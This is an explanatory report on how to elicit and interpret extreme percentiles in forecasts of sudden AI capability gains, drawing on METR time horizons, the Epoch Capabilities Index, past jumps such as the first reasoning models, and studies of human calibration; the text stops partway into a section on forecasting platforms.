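# Eliciting the extreme tails of forecasts about sudden AI capability gains

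## What does the 1st percentile of a capability jump mean?

The middle of a forecast of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) holds the outcomes the forecaster finds likely. Its two tails hold outcomes the forecaster gives only a few chances in a hundred, such as AI systems barely improving over the next two years or improving far faster than they ever have. People who write safety plans and regulations often need the fast extreme, because their measures have to be ready before a dangerous capability arrives. There have been too few cases of sudden progress to estimate how often it happens, so the probabilities come largely from people's judgment.

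### Quantiles, calibration and overprecision

A quantile, or percentile, is the value that a person thinks the outcome will fall below with a stated probability. Elicitation is a structured procedure for expressing a person's uncertainty in such numbers. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, used a taxi journey to show how hard this can be. He asked people on a training course to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow airport by 17:45 on a Friday. Google Maps estimated the trip at 33 minutes in usual traffic. Each participant gave a 95th percentile for the journey time and a "plausible" upper bound, which they were "almost sure" the time would stay below. The 95th percentile came first on half of the exercise sheets, and the plausible bound came first on the other half.

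The first answer averaged about 90 minutes whether people were asked for a 95% or a 99% bound. O'Hagan's explanation is that people asked for a 95% bound look for a value that seems very likely to be high enough, and would give much the same value if asked for 99%. He acknowledged that he had only one small sample. If he is right, many people have no separate 1st and 5th percentiles in mind until asked for them.

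Forecasters are calibrated when events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply. If a calibrated driver gives a 95th percentile for the length of each of a hundred journeys, about five will take longer than the stated time. Overprecision means stating ranges so narrow that outcomes fall outside them too often. O'Hagan, who calls it overconfidence, reports that in studies where people gave 95% ranges, perhaps as few as 65% of the ranges contained the true value. Some of that shortfall may have occurred because the researchers picked quantities with surprising answers.

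### How to measure capability

Journey times come in minutes. AI capability has no natural unit, and forecasters mostly use one of three substitutes.

The time horizon comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR times professionals on software tasks, runs the AI on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). An AI with a two-hour time horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, because the time horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works.

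The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), built by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, into a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the method, which can place models on the same scale even when they took different tests. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI estimates that, when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

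Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a developer uses ten times as much computation as before, with algorithms that need a third as much for the same result, effective compute rises thirtyfold. Effective compute measures what goes into a model, so a forecast of it must still be converted into a forecast of what the model can do.

All of these measures become less reliable at the high end, where the fast tail lies. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities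 most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

### What people call a jump

A capability jump, in the strict sense, is a gain between successive models, or over a short period, that is much larger than the previous trend implied. A recent candidate is Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In a pre-release evaluation, METR (2026) called it "a substantial step above" an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, "on verifiable tasks". After a jump, progress may return to its old pace, in which case every later milestone arrives early by the same amount. For example, if the trend is 14 ECI points a year, a 7-point jump brings each later milestone forward by six months.

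A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress. Epoch AI finds one in its index after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the models without reasoning. The gap between the old trend and the new one may look small in the first months, but it keeps widening.

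People also speak of a jump when an AI goes quickly from failing at a task to succeeding at it. Steady progress can cause this. Suppose an AI's odds of solving a task triple every quarter. Over one year, its chance of success rises from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and then 90%. In the year before, the same steady growth had raised it only from about 0.1% to 10%, and observers would have seen the AI fail nearly every time. The effect is stronger for a job made of many steps. If ten independent steps must all go right, the chance of finishing is 0.1% when each step succeeds half the time, and 35% when each succeeds nine times in ten. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) treats as unresolved whether new abilities really appear suddenly or only seem to because of how people measure them, and describes the underlying trend as "steady rather than sudden". The change from failure to success matters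 to planners either way, because danger tends to come from particular abilities. This kind of jump is also the easiest to foresee, if someone tracks the odds while they are still low.

It is difficult to tell a leap from a trend break while it is happening. In November 2026 METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A forum commenter redrew METR's graph using only the largest Anthropic model family of each period (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). Those points fit a leap when the Mythos family appeared, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. This is one person's fit to a handful of points, and it depends on which models are included. But the two readings imply quite different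 forecasts for 2027, and a few more months of data may not show which is right.

### Early dates and high levels

The phrase "1st percentile" is ambiguous because its meaning depends on what is being forecast. If forecasters predict when AI will reach a given level, the 1st percentile is a very early date, which implies fast progress. If they predict what level AI will reach by a given date, or how big the next gain will be, the 1st percentile is a very low value, which implies near-stagnation, and the 99th percentile implies fast progress. Taken literally, then, the 1st percentile of a capability jump is little or no jump. People usually use the phrase to mean the fast tail, the part of a forecast in which AI advances unusually quickly. This tail covers the 1st and 5th percentiles of an arrival date and the 95th and 99th percentiles of a capability level.

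The two versions are equivalent so long as capability never falls. Let X(t) be the best level that any AI has reached by date t, and let T(h) be the date on which level h first arrives. A best-so-far record cannot go down, so level h has arrived by date t exactly when X(t) is at least h. These are two descriptions of one event, and they must have the same probability:

P(T(h) ≤ t) = P(X(t) ≥ h)

If there is a 5% probability that capability reaches level h by date t, then t is the 5th percentile of the date on which h arrives. There is a 95% chance that the level at t is still below h, so h is the 95th percentile of the level at t.

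If an AI's time horizon is 5 hours at the start of a year, it must double four times to reach 80 hours. At a constant doubling rate, that happens within twelve months only if the doubling time is three months or less. A forecaster who gives such rapid doubling a 5% chance thereby puts the 5th percentile of the arrival date for 80 hours at the end of the year, and the 95th percentile of the year-end time horizon at 80 hours.

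Real forecasts translate in the same way. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra gave percentiles for what the longest would be at the end of that year. She later recorded them in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Cotra's forecast for the level at the end of 2026 | The same forecast as an arrival date |
|---|---|
| 20th percentile: about 15 hours | The end of 2026 is the 80th percentile of the date for 15 hours |
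| Median: 24 hours | The end of 2026 is the median date for 24 hours |
| 80th percentile: about 40 hours | The end of 2026 is the 20th percentile of the date for 40 hours |

Each row covers only one date and one level. Readers cannot work out her 5th percentile for the arrival of 40 hours from her 80th percentile for December 2026. That 5th percentile must be an earlier date, which she did not state.

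Quantiles of dates and levels also do not depend on how the scale is spaced. If 40 hours is someone's 80th percentile, it is still their 80th percentile on a logarithmic axis. Comparisons of the size of jumps do depend on the spacing. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A forum post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes a similar point about the ECI, whose intervals depend on modelling assumptions much as those of IQ do. The answer to a question about "a jump twice as large as any before" can thus depend on the scale, unlike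 the answer to one about a 40-hour time horizon by December.

### Uncertainty about which process is at work

A forecaster can be unsure in two ways. They may know the process behind progress but not exactly what it will produce, as a driver may know the usual traffic but not Friday's. Or they may not know which process is operating, as when the road may have closed. Epoch AI's forecast for its own index covers only the first kind of uncertainty. It extends the straight line through the best reasoning models and adds a band from the 5th to the 95th percentile for the next leading model. For the end of 2026, the line is at about 170 and the band runs from 166 to 176. The band includes uncertainty about the slope and about how far models will land from the line, but it is calculated on the assumption that the trend continues.

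Epoch AI's figures for 2024 show how a forecast based on an older trend can miss a jump. o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, came out in September with a score of 136.6. That was within the band around the older trend line, for models without reasoning, whose 95th percentile was then just under 138. By mid-December that percentile had risen to about 139, and OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7. Epoch AI drew the line afterwards, so this wasn't a failed forecast, but a forecaster relying on the old line would also have put o1's score above the 95th percentile.

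Simple arithmetic shows why doubt about the process takes over in the tail. The probability of passing a level h is a weighted sum over the possible processes k, where w is the weight that the forecaster gives to each:

P(level > h) = Σ w(k) × P(level > h | process k)

Suppose that progress on the ECI either kept to Epoch AI's line or doubled its pace in June 2026, when the fitted data end. Doubling would put the line at about 178 by the end of the year, above the 95th percentile of the published band. If scores follow a bell curve of the same width around either line, the chance of a score above 180 is about 0.5% on the old line and 29% on the faster one. A forecaster who gives the doubling a weight of 10% should put the overall chance at a little over 3%, with more than four-fifths of that coming from the doubling scenario. With a weight of 2%, the overall chance drops to 1%, and 180 becomes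 the 99th percentile. The overall chance depends mainly on this weight, which is a judgment, and better measurement of the old line would hardly change it.

The data give that judgment only modest support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well each predicted data left out of the fit, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Yet an earlier Epoch AI analysis had placed the break in its index in April 2024, some months before reasoning models came out. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential material from inside the company also had "multiple plausible interpretations". Longer-range forecasts depend even more on the choice of curve. In one well-known model of AI timelines that METR cites, changing a single parameter for how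 quickly successive doublings of the time horizon get easier can move the arrival of an "Automated Coder" anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

Cotra's forecast shows how fast a person's view of the process can change. She had set her median a little above the long-run trend because recent progress might have been faster. In February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error. By early March, Cotra was guessing that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours, two and a half times her 80th percentile from seven weeks earlier.

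A safety plan timed to the median arrival date of a dangerous capability has a 50% chance of coming too late. The planner needs the fast tail of the forecast: the date by which the capability has only a 1% or 5% chance of arriving, or the level that AI has only that chance of passing by a given date.

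## How large have jumps in AI capability been so far?

Giving a capability gain a 1% chance implies that such gains are rare, and the obvious way to check this is to look at past gains. The record is short, because the ECI covers leading models consistently only from OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 onwards, with patchy coverage back to late 2021.

### Before and after reasoning models

The trend break in the index began with a jump of about 4.7 points. When o1-mini came out on 12 September 2024, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3, and its line for other models stood at about 132.6. The difference equals roughly nine months of progress at the old rate of 6 points a year. The gap then widened because the line for reasoning models rose faster, at 14 points a year.

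Epoch AI compared curves in April 2026 and found much the same pattern. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and a specially built mathematics index, the best predictions came from two separate lines, with a one-off jump between them and the second line two to three times as steep as the first. Several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, was the only measure that showed no acceleration. A single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent training at such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics,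 where a computer can check the answer. This lets developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. Progress on work that is harder to check may have been steadier.

Published rates for the index differ, partly because the analyses start at different points. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the gain at about 8 points a year before the break and 15 after it, and dated the break to 8 April 2024. Its data begin in December 2021, and the best score rises from 104 to 126 by March 2023, then hardly changes for a year. The 8-point rate averages that rise and the flat year, whereas the newer analysis starts with GPT-4 and leaves out the rise.

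The two analyses also fitted their lines differently. The earlier one fitted a single bent line to 17 record-setting models and placed the bend at the date that fitted best. A line like this cannot show a sudden step, so any step in the data would appear as a steeper slope or a shift in the date of the bend. The newer analysis sorted models by type and fitted two lines that did not have to meet.

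The evidence that AI progress accelerated is stronger than the evidence for when it did. The estimated date of the break may have depended partly on how one model was dated. The earlier data give Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 in May 2024, while the newer data separate its May version, at 127.2, from its September version, at 132.7. Crediting the higher score to May would tend to make the break appear earlier. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the break ran from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before the first reasoning models came out. The same analysis found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizon, and dated it to October 2024. Epoch AI reports that its conclusions do not change much without the pre-2023 models.

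### Gains from one record to the next

Yearly rates average out individual jumps, but subtracting the previous high on the index from each new high shows them. Epoch AI's table, with data up to 1 September 2026, includes 18 models that set a new high, from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which gives 17 gains. The median gain is 1.96 points. The largest is 6.64, when o1-mini overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the next largest is 6.03, when o1 overtook o1-mini. No other gain exceeds 3.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two newer models in its title now top the index.

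o1-mini's gain was a jump in the strict sense. It came 84 days after the previous record, and the old trend implied a rise of only about 1.5 points in that time. Its exact size is less certain, because the 90% interval for o1-mini's score allows a gain of anything from 3 to 8 points. It also isn't the largest if the list starts earlier. In the Epoch AI data that reach back to 2021, GPT-3.5 beat the previous record by 8.7 points, and GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 7.2. Those early scores rest on few benchmarks, and GPT-3.5's interval runs from 104 to 122.

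Seventeen gains are far too few to locate a 99th percentile. Suppose, generously, that they are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. The chance that none of them exceeds the true 99th percentile is

0.99¹⁷ ≈ 84%

The list probably contains no gain above the 99th percentile, and there is a 42% chance that it contains none above the 95th. A list would need 299 gains to have a 95% chance of including at least one above the 99th percentile, and at the pace since GPT-4, that many would take nearly sixty years to accumulate.

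If the past 17 gains and the next one are interchangeable, the next has a 1 in 18 chance of being the largest. But the true chance of a gain above 6.64 points, the largest so far, could be as high as 16% without making the past 17 gains very surprising. The data are therefore consistent with both a 1% and a 10% forecast for such a gain. Statistical models can extrapolate past the largest gain, but only by adding assumptions about the shape of the tail.

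The list also represents slow progress poorly. A model has to beat the old record to get onto it, so every gain is positive, and stagnation appears only as a long gap between entries. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The next longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. Frequent releases also split progress into smaller gains. For example, o3-pro arrived eight weeks after o3 and added less than half a point. Measuring the gain over fixed periods avoids both problems.

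| Period | Highest ECI score at the end | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 126.2 | 0 |
| First half of 2024 | 130.0 | 3.8 |
| Second half of 2024 | 142.7 | 12.7 |
| First half of 2025 | 147.5 | 4.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 155.1 | 7.6 |
| First half of 2026 | 162.5 | 7.4 |

In the second half of 2024, AI capability advanced by as much as it would have in roughly two years at the old rate. This is the most useful number in the record for judging the fast tail of a forecast, but it is one of only six observations.

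### One gain reaching several laboratories

OpenAI's first reasoning models produced the two largest gains. Over the next six months, three other developers made gains of similar size with their own reasoning models. The figures below come from Epoch AI's scores and compare each model with its developer's previous best.

| Developer | Previous best | Reasoning model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (August 2024) | o1-mini (September 2024) | 7.6 |
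| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 6.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 7.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 8.4 |

Not every reasoning model made this gain. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored only a point above its predecessor. Still, the pattern looks much more like one advance spreading through the industry than four separate surprises. The leap appears in late 2024 in the overall record, but not until March 2025 in Google's models.

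These gains support describing the period as a jump, but later results support describing it as a steeper slope. Since the start of 2025, no record has beaten the last by more than 3.2 points, yet the index has kept rising at more than twice its old rate. The time horizon behaved similarly. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that its doubling time was about 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. He saw no very large jumps, although developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

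AI progress in 2024 and 2025 could have involved a one-time jump, a lasting increase in the rate of improvement, and the spread of advances between laboratories, each with different implications for forecasting the next surprise. If the reasoning gain was a single event, the index since GPT-4 contains only one independent example of a large jump, and a base rate drawn from one example is close to a guess. If the faster rate has lasted, forecasts should start from the new trend, and a gain that would once have been extreme is now ordinary. If advances spread within months, a jump at one developer is a warning that others may soon follow, so planners can anticipate some jumps by watching the leader.

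### The acceleration at Anthropic

Catching up also complicates METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace of progress. The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

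METR's main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, to explain the gap. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR also warned that overfitting to benchmarks, or Anthropic's comparatively slow growth in the past, could have inflated the estimate.

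Epoch AI's public scores show a similar gap. Anthropic's best score rose by 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a 1.7-fold speed-up. Over the same two periods, growth in the best score from any developer sped up only 1.2-fold. Anthropic began the later period 3 points behind the leader and ended it in the lead. Comparing end points is crude, and ending at a new record makes the later growth look faster, but part of Anthropic's acceleration does seem to come from catching up with the leader.

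The cause of the speed-up matters for the fast tail because an acceleration driven by AI could reinforce itself. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up but said it had no decisive evidence. EconoTimes reports that faster growth in training computation did not explain the speed-up and that factors unrelated to AI probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed, with some answers in informal internal polls putting the acceleration as high as 12 times. METR gave those answers little weight because the respondents had not deliberated much.

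Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to take the overall judgment largely on trust.

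A related dispute concerned Anthropic's public risk report from August, which put the effect of AI on the company's research at "not yet" a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that the company exceeded that. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. When uncertainty is this wide, a small choice of method can determine which side of a threshold a company reports.

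### How tests create and hide jumps

A test can only detect a jump in capability if it includes tasks that are too hard for current models. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. The results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, and a little extra information from Anthropic supported that reading, but without an upper limit the results cannot rule out a jump.

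A shortage of long tasks has the same effect. Cotra notes that the 95% interval around METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had an estimate of 4.8 hours. Even if that earlier figure were exact, the gain could have been anything from a 10% increase to a nearly fourteenfold one. METR had also guessed, rather than measured, the human times for most of the suite's few very long tasks.

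METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Going from Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours to a 40-hour week takes about three doublings, or eleven months at that pace. The comparison is loose because the tasks changed, but it suggests fast growth along a trend rather than a single leap.

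Models performed less impressively on tasks that called for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models can improve suddenly on tasks with checkable answers without a similar jump in research judgment, so a forecaster has to specify which kind of jump a tail forecast refers to.

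The time scale itself can stretch or shrink a jump. In the simpler of the two statistical models that Nguyen and Fithian fitted, the log-odds that an AI succeeds at a task depend on its ability, α, and on the difficulty, f, of tasks that take a person time t:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the two terms cancel. The more slowly difficulty rises with human time, the further a given gain in ability moves that point. At a quarter of the usual slope, an improvement that would normally double the time horizon appears as four doublings, or a sixteenfold rise. This distorts the early part of METR's chart most, because difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For some models in that range, the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

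Nobody knows the slope beyond the longest tasks in that suite, which took people up to 30 hours. Another flat stretch there would make a small gain in ability look like a leap, and a steep one would hide a large gain. Repeated runs also help less than independent ones would. On 83% of AI-task pairs, every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

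METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. By contrast, a systematic error in the human task times, as large as the typical difference between people, shifted the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, an untested bias that could change the doubling time as well.

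Researchers have also disagreed about whether individual skills appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributed these jumps to the scoring. More than 92% of the claimed cases in a large set of benchmark tasks appeared under two metrics, one of which gives no credit unless the whole answer matches exactly. Much of the suddenness disappeared when the scoring gave partial credit.

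*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which models performed at chance until their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, fell below a certain value. The threshold remained even with smoother scoring. If such thresholds are common, some abilities do arrive abruptly, although a developer who tracks the loss may be able to tell when a model is near one.

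### Jumps in other technologies

Because AI has so little history, forecasters sometimes turn to older technologies. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, examined nearly forty technological trends for sudden breaks, and Grace (2020) summarised the results in *Discontinuous progress in history*. The project measured each break by how many years of progress at the previous rate it delivered at once. Ten events clearly delivered more than a century of progress, including the first nuclear weapons (in explosive energy for a given weight) and the SS Great Eastern, a steamship of 1858 (in ship size).

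The largest recent jump in AI came from o1-mini and o1, which together raised the ECI by about two years of progress at the old rate, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts treated as a substantial discontinuity. But the older cases show that jumps equal to a century of progress happen, so forecasters have no grounds for giving them a probability of zero.

The ten events do not give a yearly probability of a sudden jump in AI. AI Impacts found many of its trends by looking for likely jumps, which makes jumps seem more common than they are. The result also depends on the measure, since the same invention can look abrupt on one and gradual on another, and sparse historical data can make slow progress look sudden. The bigger problem for safety planning is that the study looked only for large jumps. A plan that allows six months to prepare for a dangerous capability can fail if one year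 of progress arrives at once, but AI Impacts would not have counted a jump that small.

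## How well do people judge 1st and 5th percentiles when the answer can be checked?

Forecasters have too few past jumps to count, so they have to judge how likely the next one is. Psychologists and risk analysts have studied such judgments since the 1960s, mostly by asking people for percentiles of quantities that the experimenter can look up or will soon observe. They then count how often the true value falls outside the stated range. If people are calibrated, it falls outside their 1st-to-99th percentile range 2% of the time and outside their 5th-to-95th percentile range 10% of the time.

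### Students and almanac questions

In the best-known experiments, reported in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1982), Alpert and Raiffa questioned Harvard students in the late 1960s. The questions had answers that could be looked up in an almanac, such as how many eggs the United States produced in 1965. Some students gave 1st and 99th percentiles, while other groups received instructions meant to elicit more extreme values.

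| What the students had to give | Share of true values that should fall outside | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 99th percentiles | 2% | More than 40% |
| 0.1th and 99.9th percentiles | 0.2% | 40% |
| "Minimum" and "maximum" values | Close to none | 47% |
| "Astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values | Close to none | 38% |

The students' ranges should have missed the true value one time in 500, but they missed it two times in five. The instructions made little difference, as in O'Hagan's taxi exercise. The students seem to have had a high and a low value in mind and given roughly those, whatever probability the experimenters named.

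Feedback reduced the students' overconfidence but didn't eliminate it. In a second experiment, Alpert and Raiffa scored the students' answers to one set of questions, showed them the results, explained calibration and told them how badly earlier groups had done. The students then answered a new set. The share of true values outside the 1st-to-99th percentile range dropped from 34% to 19%. The range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, which should hold half of the true values, also improved, from 34% before the feedback to 44% after it. The students were then nearly right about the middle of their distributions, but outcomes they had given a 2% chance still occurred more than nine times as often as they should have.

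If the errors follow a bell curve, a 98% range that misses 34% of the time would have to be about 2.4 times as wide to miss only 2% of the time. A range that misses 19% of the time would have to be about 1.8 times as wide.

Other researchers found the same thing with different people and questions. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review for the US Defense Department's research agency, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) called overly narrow ranges a "nearly universal bias". Across the studies they reviewed, 20 to 50% of true values lay outside the 1st-to-99th percentile range. If the misses split evenly between the two ends, 10 to 25% of true values fell below what people called their 1st percentile. But most of the studies counted both ends together, so they don't show whether people judge one end worse than the other.

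The choice of questions may account for part of this. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that an experimenter who puts a few questions to many people can easily include too many with surprising answers, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Such questions make even sensible people look overconfident. But a test would need a great many of these questions to produce a miss rate ten or more times too high.

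Weather forecasters did much better. They gave well-calibrated probabilities for events such as rain, and some data suggested that their ranges for quantities such as the next day's high temperature were wide enough. US forecasters had been giving probabilities every day for several years and learned the outcome within a day or so. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought this experience might explain their skill, but could not rule out training, special instructions or something about the quantities themselves.

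Practice has had weaker effects in other studies. In a series of training experiments, Pickhardt and Wallace (1974) found that untrained people had particular difficulty with the extremes of their distributions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people to give better-calibrated probabilities and then tested them on other tasks. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants had used probabilities quite well on some tasks before training, which suggests that choosing the right people may matter as much as teaching them.

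### Working experts

Students guessing at egg production might do worse than specialists in their own field. The largest body of evidence on specialists comes from Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, who developed a method for testing experts on seed questions, which are questions from the expert's own field whose answers the organisers know, or will soon know, but the expert does not. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes 45 panels in which 521 experts gave 67,001 distributions on subjects such as nuclear safety, volcanoes, dams and operational risk in banking. Only some of these distributions, those for seed questions, can be scored.

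The experts usually gave a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These three values divide the possible outcomes into four intervals, with probabilities p of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The organisers then compare these with s, the shares of the N true values that fell into each interval, by calculating

2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

This number is zero when the shares match the probabilities, and it grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would diverge at least that much through bad luck. Cooke's method approximates this probability with a standard chi-square distribution. The scores below come from applying the formula to an expert who answers ten seed questions, a common number, and assuming that the outcomes inside the range fall about equally on either side of the medians.

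| True values outside the 5th-to-95th range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 of 10, one at each end | 0.83 |
| 4 of 10, two at each end | 0.10 |
| 5 of 10, two at one end and three at the other | 0.01 |
| 7 of 10, three at one end and four at the other | 0.0001 |

By the usual statistical convention, an expert fails with a score below 0.05. The test is lenient, since an expert whose 90% ranges miss four times in ten can still pass. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) covers 49 panels held after 2006, on subjects from melting ice sheets to food prices after Brexit. The 516 experts made 6,508 assessments that could be checked, and only 133 of the experts passed. About 490 would have passed if all of them had been calibrated.

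The failures can't be converted directly into a share of outcomes outside the ranges, because an expert can also fail by being wrong in one direction, for instance if nine of ten true values fall below the stated medians, even when none falls outside the range. But with ten questions, anyone whose 90% ranges miss the true value five or more times is certain to fail.

The best and worst experts' scores in a panel generally differed by a factor of at least 10,000, roughly the difference between the top and bottom rows of the table above. Most panels nevertheless had one or two members who passed.

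Some of that spread could be luck, because ten questions is a small sample. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are therefore better at this than others, which is the reason for giving them more weight when combining a panel's answers.

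### Error bars in physics

Physicists who measure constants of nature have more data than almost any other experts, and they routinely report their uncertainty. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Henrion and Fischhoff compared historical measurements and recommended values with later, more precise values and found that the reported uncertainties were consistently too small.

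In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second for the speed of light, give or take 4. The modern value is about 299,792, so he was off by around four times his stated uncertainty. Even if his range was meant to have only a 50% chance of containing the true value, the probability of a miss that large would be about 0.6% under a normal distribution.

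Henrion and Fischhoff saw a parallel with the psychologists' findings. Repeating a measurement reduces random error but not an error that affects every repetition, such as one caused by a badly calibrated instrument. Physicists have to judge how large such an error might be, and repeated readings from the same instrument offer little help. Someone extending a trend in AI capability has a similar problem judging the chance that the trend will break.

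### Small probabilities on forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms collect probabilities for named events instead of values for named percentiles. On Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if the event happens, so a price of 5 cents implies a probability of about 5%. Manifold uses play money, and Metaculus combines forecasts without any trading.

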